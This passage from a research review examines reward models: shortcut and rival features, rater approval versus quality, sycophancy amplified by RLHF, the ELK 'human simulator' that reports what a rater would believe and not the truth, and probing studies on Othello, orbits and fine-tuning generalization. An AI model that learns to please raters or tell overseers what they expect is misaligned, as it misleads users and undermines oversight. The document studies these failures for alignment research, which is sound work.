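Recent experiments on reward models mostly vary the evidence and don't measure extractability. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) comes closest to isolating what a model brings to training. It trained Bradley-Terry reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of pairs. With clean labels, the correlation between score and reply length was 0.16. With half the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but the scores still weren't random, and their correlation with length rose to 0.39.

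This would be expected if length is among the easiest features to extract. In a finite dataset, random labels slightly favor longer or shorter replies by chance, and a model that extracts length easily can learn that correlation. The direction should then vary between runs. If every run favors longer replies, the starting model must already lean that way. The size of the increase is uncertain because the clean correlation is an ordinary one and the other is a rank correlation.

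Other researchers deliberately add a competing feature to the training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right." into a share of the training replies, for example 40 percent. On natural examples, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model was generally the least accurate of the models compared, particularly when the share was high. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added a flattering prefix to 80 percent of the chosen replies in HH-RLHF and 20 percent of the rejected ones.

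The 80/20 design gives the rival feature a large advantage. If the prefixes are independent, the prefix appears only on the chosen reply in 64 percent of pairs and only on the rejected reply in 4 percent. A reward based only on the prefix gets 80 percent of the pairs right, counting ties as half, which is well above the accuracy of Kirin's probe on the unaltered pairs. Learning the prefix therefore reduces the reward model's loss, and no subtle bias toward easy features is needed to explain why the model learns it. A better test of the hypothesis would plant two rival features that predict the labels equally well but have different description lengths.

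*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests whether reward models rely on surface features more than their training data justify. It measures how strongly these features correlate with human labels in 2,500 training examples, and with the preferences of reward models trained on the same dataset. It counts a larger correlation in the model as overreliance. A feature's extractability could produce such a gap, but so could the lack of noise in the model's choices. If people prefer the longer of two otherwise equal replies 60 percent of the time, a model that always picks the more likely winner will pick the longer one every time. Comparing the model's predicted probabilities with the human rates would avoid this problem.

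Developers can also supply evidence against a rival with ties. Take two equally good replies, only one of which contains hedging words, and label the pair a tie. The loss is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the score gap, and it is lowest at $\Delta = 0$. Training on the pair therefore pulls the weight on hedging words toward zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses ties by their estimated influence on a model's reliance on spurious features, since some ties help more than others.

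Lovering's and Cruz's experiments each test a target feature against one rival, but real preference data contain many rivals. Lamparth and colleagues describe deployed reward models as relying on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. They cite a study in which balancing the data for length weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer reply. A developer would therefore need to know more than how extractable one target is relative to one rival.

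### When the rival is approval

In all the experiments with two features, the target predicts the label perfectly, but this isn't true of human preference data. Raters choose the reply that looks better to them, so a feature like "raters would approve of this" can match the labels even where "this is good" doesn't. A pretrained model could encode both features, since its training text contains many of people's judgments as well as the things they judge.

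Where the two features disagree, the labels now match the rival, and more data of the same kind increases the rival's advantage. Only predictable errors matter here. If a tired rater clicks the wrong button at random, neither feature predicts the error. But if raters regularly prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, a model of their approval can learn that preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of labeler bias and proves that it predicts when the learned reward will favor agreement with the user over correctness. It also proves that training a policy on the reward increases sycophancy if agreeing replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring replies.

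*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that training might pick up real human values anyway. Neural networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal representation of trees, sometimes a single neuron. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest, such as the pattern of the bark. If human values can be summarized in a similar way, a model trained for prediction may represent them simply too, which Wentworth gave about a 70 percent chance.

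The next step is reward training on flawed human data. The model can score well by using the representation of values it already has, but it would score better by modeling the raters. The step therefore requires data accurate enough for training to pick up human values, but too noisy for it to pick up the raters' behavior instead. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, and the whole path about 10 percent.

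The bit-counting inequality makes the window easier to see. Suppose goodness takes $B$ fewer bits to extract than approval, and raters make predictable errors on a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs. Approval then explains those errors and saves about $H(\varepsilon)$ bits per pair, so goodness remains the cheaper description only while

$$n < \frac{B}{H(\varepsilon)}.$$

If $B$ is 285 bits and $\varepsilon$ is 2 percent, the window ends at about 2,000 pairs. For it to extend to 1.4 million comparisons, the size of Meta's collection, $B$ would have to be nearly 200,000 bits. If approval is as easy to extract as goodness, there is no window.

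A commenter on the essay raised probably the most serious objection to it. A model that predicts well enough to have a concept of human values will also have concepts of what people *say* about values, probably several for different groups. Human feedback will match at least one of these more closely than it matches the values themselves. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected the path to fail even if his claims about abstraction were right. He was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values themselves are.

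Probe results provide little evidence about which of the two features is easier to extract. Most of the moral variables found in pretrained models are based on human judgments. When Alizadeh and colleagues recover people's labels for everyday acts, for instance, the score is the same whether the model is using "this is wrong" or "people call this wrong". Factual questions that people often get wrong are more useful, because the true answer differs from the popular one. Liu and colleagues' high scores on TruthfulQA suggest that a frozen model can help distinguish truth from popular belief, though their models were post-trained.

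Trained reward models use agreement with the user as well as correctness. Fein and colleagues took only questions on which a reward model already gave the right answer the highest score, then added a message in which the user suggested an answer. All five reward models they tested showed statistically significant sycophancy, although four recent ones did much better than an older one based on DeBERTa. Simple failure to identify the right answer can't explain the result, since the models could do so without the message.

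Written principles may not remove the rival feature either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the language model Gemma choose between replies guided by Claude's constitution, then fitted a reward to those choices as a combination of named criteria. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. Because the criterion was named, a developer could see the problem and replace the weight with a penalty, which made the trained models less sensitive to users' stated opinions. A reward head on an ordinary representation has no labeled weight that a developer could change in this way.

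### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the same question when raters can't see everything that matters. An AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. The prediction model has to represent the tampering to predict the picture, but a human who sees only the picture would approve the plan. The paper therefore adds a second output head, the reporter, trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation, much as a reward head shares the base model's representation.

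Because humans label only cases they can understand, two kinds of reporter fit the labels equally well. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and if even one label reflects such a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better.

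When the labels are perfect, the choice depends on which reporter is easier to learn, and Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favor the translator. One is to penalize complexity, since the translator requires only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, while the simulator requires a whole model of human reasoning. But the mapping gets more complex as the predictor's concepts become more numerous and less like human ones, and the complexity of simulating a person stays the same, so for a large enough predictor the simulator could be simpler.

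Another option is to penalize computation, which should favor the translator because it can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising, but it fails if human beliefs are easy to predict on the training cases. Penalizing a reporter for waiting until the predictor has worked out the final video can also fail. If a thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal, it's certain what people will believe before it's certain what is true. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a reward for answers that vary more with the predictor's internal state, but a simulator could earn it by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable.

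These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible predictor for which it fails, so they show that training could produce the simulator, without estimating how often it would. There is some reason for concern about language models. They note that if a predictor already models people, the reporter can reuse that model, and a language model learns by predicting what people write. It may therefore take little computation to extract what a rater would think of a reply.

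OpenAI made a more optimistic case in January 2026, when discussing training models to confess when they have broken the rules of a task. It hypothesized that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward, because telling the truth takes less effort than constructing an elaborate lie. This argument about relative extractability is plausible where the grader might catch a false confession. It is weaker where the grader shares the model's mistake, because the model can repeat the mistake without an elaborate lie, and the reward will not correct it.

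Using raters who differ in what they know and which mistakes they make could make approval harder to learn, because a model of their approval has to predict each rater's errors, while a model of the truth doesn't. This raises $B$ but doesn't help with errors that nearly all raters share.

The more direct remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the rater. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Training on these labels penalizes a simulator of the ordinary observer, just as rival-only examples penalize a shortcut. But it might then produce a simulator of the best-informed human, which would still fail on tampering that no person could understand. For the uncertainty reward, an answer key can replace the operator, because a confident wrong answer can be labeled wrong even if raters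 would have liked it. Tact and fairness have no answer key, so labels for those rewards can be no better than the judgment of the best-informed people available.

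## Does a feature that is easy to read beforehand generalize better afterwards?

Even when no rival feature competes with the target, a model may fit every training example and still fail to generalize to new ones. Two studies from late 2026 test whether a model's representations before training predict this. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) compares many features within each model and finds that features that are easier to read before fine-tuning generalize much better afterwards. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) compares many models on one task and finds that the pretrained representation strongly affects how well a model generalizes, but that a probe predicts the outcome only weakly. Both studies concern fine-tuning in general, and neither trains a reward.

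### Relabeling what a model already knows

Mehri and Schütze start from a relation that a pretrained model already encodes, such as which continent a place is in. They give each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tune the model to answer "crab" for Paris and the matching animal for other places, without mentioning continents, and test it on places they left out. A model that answers "crab" for Munich has to rely on what it learned about Munich in pretraining, since nothing there links the city to crabs. Reward training is similar in that it attaches something new, a high or low score, to a distinction that the model may already make.

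The prompts present the new facts as part of a novel in which every entry in a book has an animal emblem, so the model doesn't learn anything false about the real world. Each training fact appears in four wordings, and the test uses a fifth. After 20 passes over the data, every model gave the right label for every training subject, so a low score on new subjects can't be explained by a failure to learn the training examples.

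The study covers 70 relations, such as the city where a company is headquartered and the official language of a town's country. Each relation has at least five possible answers. The eleven models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and some are only pretrained while others are also post-trained.

To measure readability, the researchers take the pretrained model's representation of the subject's last token, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", and train a linear probe to predict the original answer. The probe doesn't see the whole representation $h$. It sees only the 16 directions $v_k$ along which the relation's subjects vary most, each rescaled to the same variance:

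$$z_k = \frac{v_k \cdot (h - \mu)}{\sigma_k}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 16,$$

where $\mu$ is the average representation and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation along $v_k$. The reduction guards against overfitting, since some relations have only a few dozen training subjects.

The researchers fit and score the probe using only the training subjects, not those held out for the final test. They divide the training subjects into ten parts, and for each part they use the other nine to choose a layer and fit the probe. The readability score is the probe's accuracy on the left-out parts, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

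Keeping only 16 directions also makes the test stricter, because a probe on the leading directions can miss a feature that is present but accounts for little of the variation in the representations. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a simulation in which a linear probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from a network with random weights, once the network had about 100 units. In a larger version with 1,024 units, the hidden variables accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the random network's representations, compared with 99 percent in a trained network of the same size. An ordinary probe scores both networks about equally.

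A faint feature is also slower to learn. Suppose gradient descent trains a linear head on frozen representations with a squared loss and step size $\eta$. After $t$ steps, the fraction of the error that remains in the head's weight along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$(1 - \eta\sigma^2)^t \approx e^{-\eta\sigma^2 t}.$$

When the error along a direction with variance 1 has fallen to 10 percent of its initial value, the error along a direction with variance 0.01 is still at 98 percent. Fine-tuning a whole network is more complicated, but this difference in speed is one reason light training might favor features that are prominent as well as readable.

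### Readable facts and recalled facts

The table shows how well different measures predict accuracy on the held-out subjects. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest correlation across models.

| Predictor | Correlation with generalization across relations |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, holding all four controls fixed | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
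| Recall, holding readability fixed | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Recall is the pretrained model's accuracy at giving the original answer. The other three controls are the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects occur in Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text. A correlation of 0.90 means readability accounts for about 81 percent of the variance between relations.

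Mehri and Schütze call a fact "inert" if the model can recall it but can't build on it. The constellations in Merullo and colleagues' study may be an example, since the model could usually name them but a linear map often missed them. This suggests that a developer using the reward for warranted doubt shouldn't rely on asking the base model for capital cities.

The main result is robust to the arbitrary choices in the design. In the smallest model, labels from 13 other categories gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93, and reassigning the animals at random made almost no difference. The correlation was 0.87 for the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B and 0.90 after post-training.

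The probe and the fine-tuned model do nearly the same job, which makes the high correlation less surprising. Both learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups, so a relation whose groups lack clear boundaries will be hard for both. The result is still informative because fine-tuning could change every weight and could therefore have drawn on knowledge that the model can recall but a linear probe can't read. It seems to have done so only to a limited extent.

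Two other explanations remain possible. Names can hint at answers, as when a town's name suggests which language people speak there. The researchers dropped two relations about spelling, but their controls don't include a classifier that sees only the names. They also controlled for how often subjects occur, but not for how often a subject and its answer occur together, which Merullo and colleagues found matters more for linearity. Frequent pairing in the pretraining text might make a relation both easier to read beforehand and more likely to generalize afterwards. Readability would then still help predict generalization, but making a feature more readable might not improve generalization by itself.

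The fine-tuned models' mistakes also suggest that fine-tuning builds on the structure that the probe reads. Each wrong label corresponds to one of the original answers, so a model that says "zebra" for Munich has in effect put Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze checked 37,571 such errors against several possible explanations, dividing the credit when more than one fit. The probe's three top-ranked answers accounted for 21.5 percent of the errors, compared with 8.8 percent after the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its questions. The pretrained model's own three top-ranked answers accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling. But the probe leaves most errors unexplained, so it predicts which relations will generalize much better than it predicts which subjects a model will get wrong.

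All of this concerns held-out examples that resemble the training data. Munich, for example, is a new subject, but it comes from the same pool as Paris.

### The same loss, but different generalization

Yang and Park used a test that differs from the training data. Their artificial world comes from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026). In it, a small model reads seven kinds of geometric statement about real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identify cities by code number and never give coordinates, so the model has to infer the map from them. A linear probe can then recover much of the map.

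They pretrained 278 models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model on the new task of finding the angle between two lines, one from a first city to a second and the other from a third to a fourth. An answer within 10 degrees counts as correct. In each training example, the four cities are either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixes the two groups.

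The models differ little on the usual measurements. Their final pretraining losses lie within 5 percent of one another, and the median model gets 89 percent on new examples of the familiar kind. But on mixed examples, accuracy runs from 7 to 50 percent. Only 15 models reach 30 percent, and 216 stay at or below 20.5 percent, which the researchers set just above the most a model can reach without a shared map of the two groups. Randomness in fine-tuning matters less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 74 percent of the variation in accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each.

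Probing the models beforehand would have improved a developer's chances of picking one of the 15 good ones. Yang and Park gave each frozen model 2,500 questions from the new task and trained a linear probe to read the correct angle at the point where the model would have to answer. The probe learned only from examples with all four cities in one group. The top tenth of models by probe score included 7 of the 15 good ones, so a random choice from that group would yield a good model about one time in four, compared with one in nineteen for a random choice from all the models.

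Selecting models with the probe would be useful to a developer, but it isn't reliable. The probe misses more than half of the good models, and its correlation with generalization across all 278 models is only 0.32. Pretraining loss has a slightly stronger correlation, −0.41, but the tenth of models with the lowest loss contains only 2 good ones. There are too few good models to establish that the probe selects them better than pretraining loss does.

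How well a probe predicts generalization depends heavily on which quantity it decodes. Measures of how well a linear map recovers the cities' coordinates, and of other general properties of the representation's shape, correlate with generalization at 0.16 at most. The answer still has to be computed from the coordinates, much as $w$ has to be computed from correctness and admitted doubt.

One reason for the low correlation is that fine-tuning can rewrite the representation. Models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalize worse (a correlation of −0.40). To limit this, Yang and Park added a penalty to the training loss,

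$$\lambda \, \lVert h_5(x) - h_5^{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h_5$ is the representation after the fifth of six layers and $h_5^{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier copy that they update from time to time. The probe's correlation with generalization then rose from 0.32 to 0.64.

The penalty also made accuracy on familiar examples more informative. Almost every model learned the training task without the penalty, including those that had to distort their maps to do so. Once the penalty was added, models with poor representations could no longer fit the task well, and accuracy on familiar examples ranged from 10 to 86 percent. A model may therefore have high held-out accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning even if its pretrained representation was a poor fit for the task.

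### Changing the representation directly

Yang and Park also changed the representations directly to see whether this would affect generalization. In one experiment, they passed each city's true coordinates through a learned linear map and added the result to the model's internal activations, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed examples rose from 17 to 90 percent. When they gave each city another city's coordinates, accuracy stayed at 17 percent, although the models still learned the familiar examples. The models therefore benefited from the correct geometry and not just from an extra label for each city. The 90 percent is best seen as an upper limit, because these models fail without the supplied coordinates.

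Another experiment copied a representation from a good model, the teacher, into a poor one. The researchers continued the poor model's pretraining with an added penalty for differing from the teacher's fifth-layer representation, then kept the penalty during fine-tuning. They tried two poor models and compared the results with other treatments:

| Treatment | First model (%) | Second model (%) |
|---|---|---|
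| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10 | 8 |
| Copying the teacher's behavior | 7 | 7 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 28 | 27 |

Training the poor model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities brought the two models' outputs closer together but didn't help with the new task. So two models can behave almost identically before fine-tuning and still differ in what they can learn from it, which is a good reason to look at their representations as well as their outputs.

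Keeping the penalty during fine-tuning was essential, because a good initial representation doesn't help much if training then overwrites it. When the researchers copied the representation and then fine-tuned without the penalty, one model reached 20 percent before falling to 13, and the other reached only 10.

The researchers also pretrained models on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models learned a separate map for each group of cities. Fine-tuning them on statements that connect the groups didn't join the maps, and none of the 25 runs passed the 20.5 percent threshold. Training a model to copy the representation of a teacher model that had seen mixed statements raised accuracy from 8 to 32 percent. A base model could have a similar problem if it represents a reward feature, such as warranted doubt, differently in medical and legal answers. A developer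 can look for this by training a probe on one subject area and testing it on another.

Part of this holds in ordinary language models. Yang and Park used Pythia, a family of open models with ten pretraining runs from different seeds at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city someone lives in and which country the city is in. They then tested whether the models could name a person's country when the training text had never combined the two facts for that person. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent across the smaller models and from 30 to 54 percent across the larger ones.

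Copying a stronger seed's representation into the weakest small model raised its accuracy from 22 to 40 percent. Accuracy reached 26 percent when the penalty only kept the model close to its own original representation. Of the two larger models that received a copy, one rose from 28 percent to 47–56 percent and the other from 37 percent to 48–55 percent. These gains came from copying deep layers. Copying the second of the small model's twelve layers added nothing beyond the effect of the penalty.

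One of the two teachers for the larger models scored only 30 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 48 percent with the penalty, so its representation was evidently better than you would guess from the first score. The Pythia experiments don't test whether a probe could have identified the good teachers beforehand, so the only evidence for prediction comes from the artificial world.

### Comparing features and comparing models

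Mehri and Schütze compare relations within a model, which can help a developer who has already chosen a base model decide which features a reward can safely depend on. Developers still choosing between base models need Yang and Park's comparison instead.

Comparing models is probably harder because they differ less. Some of the 70 relations are nearly unreadable and others are easy to read, while models that differ only in seed have all learned from the same text. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. If the spread of the predictor shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its original size and the scatter around the trend doesn't change, a correlation $r$ becomes

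$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.33 if $u$ is one sixth. We can't calculate the real value of $u$, because the two studies use different probes and tasks, and only one used test data that resembles the training data. But the formula shows that 0.90 and 0.32 aren't necessarily in conflict.

The earlier paper *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) deliberately compared a wide range of models, 25 in all, from five families including RoBERTa and ALBERT. Twenty of these were copies that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text. They probed each model's twelve layers for seven properties of sentences, such as tense and whether the subject is singular, which gave 84 scores per model. A linear regression then used three of these scores to predict the model's accuracy after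 fine-tuning on each of six language tasks.

The prediction errors were 42 to 81 percent smaller than those of a regression on random numbers. Probing took about two hours of computing, compared with 30 GPU hours for fine-tuning. But there are 95,284 ways to choose three scores from 84, and Zhu and colleagues reported the best choice for each task. They did not select the random numbers this way, so part of the improvement probably comes from the selection. Telling a damaged model from an intact one is also easier than ranking several intact ones.

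The most predictive probes have little to do with the tasks they predict. For judging whether a film review is positive, the three best probes tested whether the subject is singular, whether neighboring words had been swapped, and whether two clauses had been swapped. These probes may mostly measure how damaged a model is. This supports an advance check less strongly than would evidence that the readability of the target feature itself predicts success.

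The general shape of a representation can predict generalization better when no fine-tuning follows. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 image-recognition networks. The newer set always had higher accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset the networks were trained to classify, but the older set tended to do better on new classes when its representations of each ImageNet class spread over more dimensions that matter for classification. Chou and colleagues measured performance on the new classes with a linear probe on frozen representations, so training could not change them. Yang and Park allowed their models to change during fine-tuning and found that general measures of shape predicted almost nothing.

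### What would have to hold for rewards

Reward models resemble the artificial world in at least one way, in that the pretraining seed matters most on unfamiliar inputs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 with five different seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each pretrained version. On held-out preference pairs about helpfulness, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 69.2 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

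The reward models disagreed much more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to choose the best of 16 new replies. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different replies more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more closely, and this gap remained with larger models. The pretrained model therefore influences the reward in ways that held-out accuracy doesn't reveal. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't probe the pretrained representations, so their results don't show whether readability explains the disagreements. Agreement also doesn't show that a reward is right, since reward models from the same pretraining run can share mistakes.

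Mehri and Schütze's result would carry over only if readability mattered in the same way for properties of whole replies. Their probe reads something the model has already learned about a named subject, at the subject's name. But for each new reply, the model must work out whether the reply's confidence fits its answer, and a reward head reads this at the last token.

The result may also not hold for preference data. In the relabeling experiment, every label was correct, each training fact appeared 80 times, and the researchers planted no rival feature. Preference labels are noisy and reflect several properties at once, and some reward models are trained on each pair only once. But large preference datasets have far more examples, which could teach a reward model features that a probe can't read at first. For example, Galatolo and Beloucif's fine-tuned classifier beat a linear probe on one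 preference dataset. High readability may therefore predict success more reliably than low readability predicts failure.

Reward training would also have to leave the representation mostly intact, as it did with Yang and Park's penalty. A single pass at a low learning rate makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A developer could check by comparing representations of the same replies before and after training.

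To adapt the relabeling experiment to rewards, researchers could measure how readable several dozen properties of replies are in a base model, then generate a set of preference pairs from each property and train a separate reward model on each set. They could then test whether the more readable properties gave better rewards, both on similar pairs and on replies from a different chatbot. Repeating this with several base models would let them compare both features and models using the same probes and the same measure of success.

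## Why can a probe find a feature that training then fails to use?

Probing a base model before training can give two kinds of wrong result. In a false pass, the probe finds the target feature in the base model, but the trained model doesn't use it. In a false fail, the base model has the feature, but in a form the probe wasn't designed to detect. Most of the evidence on both errors comes from studies of board games, simulated planets and fine-tuning in general rather than reward models.

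### One board, two codings

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. The model was never shown a board, but a nonlinear probe could recover the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes did poorly.

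In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from whether a disc was black or white to whether it belonged to the player about to move.

| Probe on OthelloGPT | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

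Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $\tau$ be $+1$ on black's turns and $-1$ on white's. The disc is black if $m\tau = 1$ and white if $m\tau = -1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $\tau$ reproduces this product, just as no weighted sum of correctness and admitted doubt reproduces $w$. The linear probe for color was probably detecting empty squares and guessing the color of the discs on the others. On average over a game, a little under half the squares are empty, so this would give an accuracy of about 73 percent.

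To test whether the model uses the board, Nanda and colleagues pushed its activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction to change the owner of a disc. They then compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the push. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that this coding is natural because legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's.

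If a reward depended on color, the linear probe's failure would correctly predict that a scalar head on the frozen model would also fail. But it would underestimate full fine-tuning, which could combine information the network already has.

A developer can look for this kind of false fail by holding the context fixed. On black's turns, every black disc belongs to the player about to move, so a linear probe for color would work if it were trained and tested only on those turns. Similarly, a chat model might represent whether a reply agrees with the user, but not which side of a debate the reply takes. A probe for the side would then work on users who share an opinion but fail on users with different opinions.

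The test data can also cause a false fail. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a linear probe's score depends on the sample size and the share of inputs that contain evidence of the feature, as well as on the geometry of the representation. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is evenly balanced, but only one reply in ten contains anything that reveals it. A perfect probe gets that tenth right and guesses the rest, so its expected accuracy is 55 percent. With 100 test replies, the standard error is about 5 points, so that result would be hard to distinguish from chance. Superposition can also cause a false fail. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that when features share overlapping directions, a linear probe may fail to recover a feature that the model represents linearly.

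### Testing what a model builds on

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) study how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new training data. They call their method an inductive bias probe, though it fine-tunes the model instead of fitting a classifier to frozen representations. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some extrapolations over others when the data allow several.

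The method assumes a set of states and a function $\phi$ that assigns a state to each input. In Othello, an input is a list of moves and its state is the resulting board, so several lists can have the same state. The researchers label each state 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on 100 labeled inputs, and record its predictions on other inputs. They do this for 100 random labelings $D$, starting from the pretrained model each time, which gives 100 fine-tuned models $\hat m_D$.

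A random labeling doesn't determine the right answer for a state that the model hasn't seen, so the researchers don't measure accuracy. They check whether the model treats two inputs alike when they have the same state, and differently when they don't. Write $\mathbf{1}(a,b)$ for a function that is 1 if two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. The score for respecting states is

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big],$$

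and the score for distinguishing states is

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big].$$

Both scores are necessary because a model that gives every input the same label always treats inputs with the same state alike, but never distinguishes between different states. The published scores are rescaled so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 means a perfect one.

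Vafa and colleagues applied this to Othello and to a simpler "lattice" problem, in which a walker on a line of five positions steps left, steps right or stays put. The LSTM in the table is an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time.

| Network | Lattice: respects | Lattice: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
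| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no pretraining | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All the pretrained networks chose legal Othello moves at least 99 percent of the time, but pretraining made the transformer no better at respecting boards and worse at distinguishing them. This is close to a false pass, because a linear probe can read the board almost perfectly from OthelloGPT, another transformer that learned the game from lists of moves. However, the two results come from different networks, so they don't prove that one network can encode the board in a form a probe can read and still fail to use it in later training.

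This seems to happen partly because the networks group boards by their legal next moves. The pretrained transformer scores 0.46 at distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves and 0.63 when the allowed moves differ. A language model might similarly group replies that usually lead to the same next words, even if some are much better than others.

Randomly labeling whole boards is a harsh test that doesn't much resemble a reward that depends on a few properties in a regular way. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three simpler functions of the board. On one of these, which color has more discs, pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 percent. The pretrained network therefore uses something related to the board, although its scores on random labelings don't show it.

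Networks with a higher ratio of the two inductive bias scores, $\text{R-IB}/(1-\text{D-IB})$, tended to be less accurate on these new tasks. The paper concludes instead that networks with better scores do better, and it reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 for this ratio but omits their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks (five designs, with and without pretraining) gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks. One network without pretraining has a ratio of about 23, while no other exceeds 5. It accounts for much of the effect, but the correlations stay negative without it. The score for respecting states, used alone, has positive correlations of 0.53 to 0.77 across the ten networks.

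### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicts the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, those positions follow from the system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on simple functions of this state, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

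They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$. To see what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbor method with access to the true state.

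The paper reports no ordinary probe of the orbit model, so this result alone doesn't show that the model would have passed one. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) later probed the released model's token embeddings and recovered the planets' coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. The model divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and starts with an unrelated vector for each, so it has to learn which bins are neighbors. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it can't compute accurate distances or forces. A developer who required a nearly perfect score would have correctly rejected this model.

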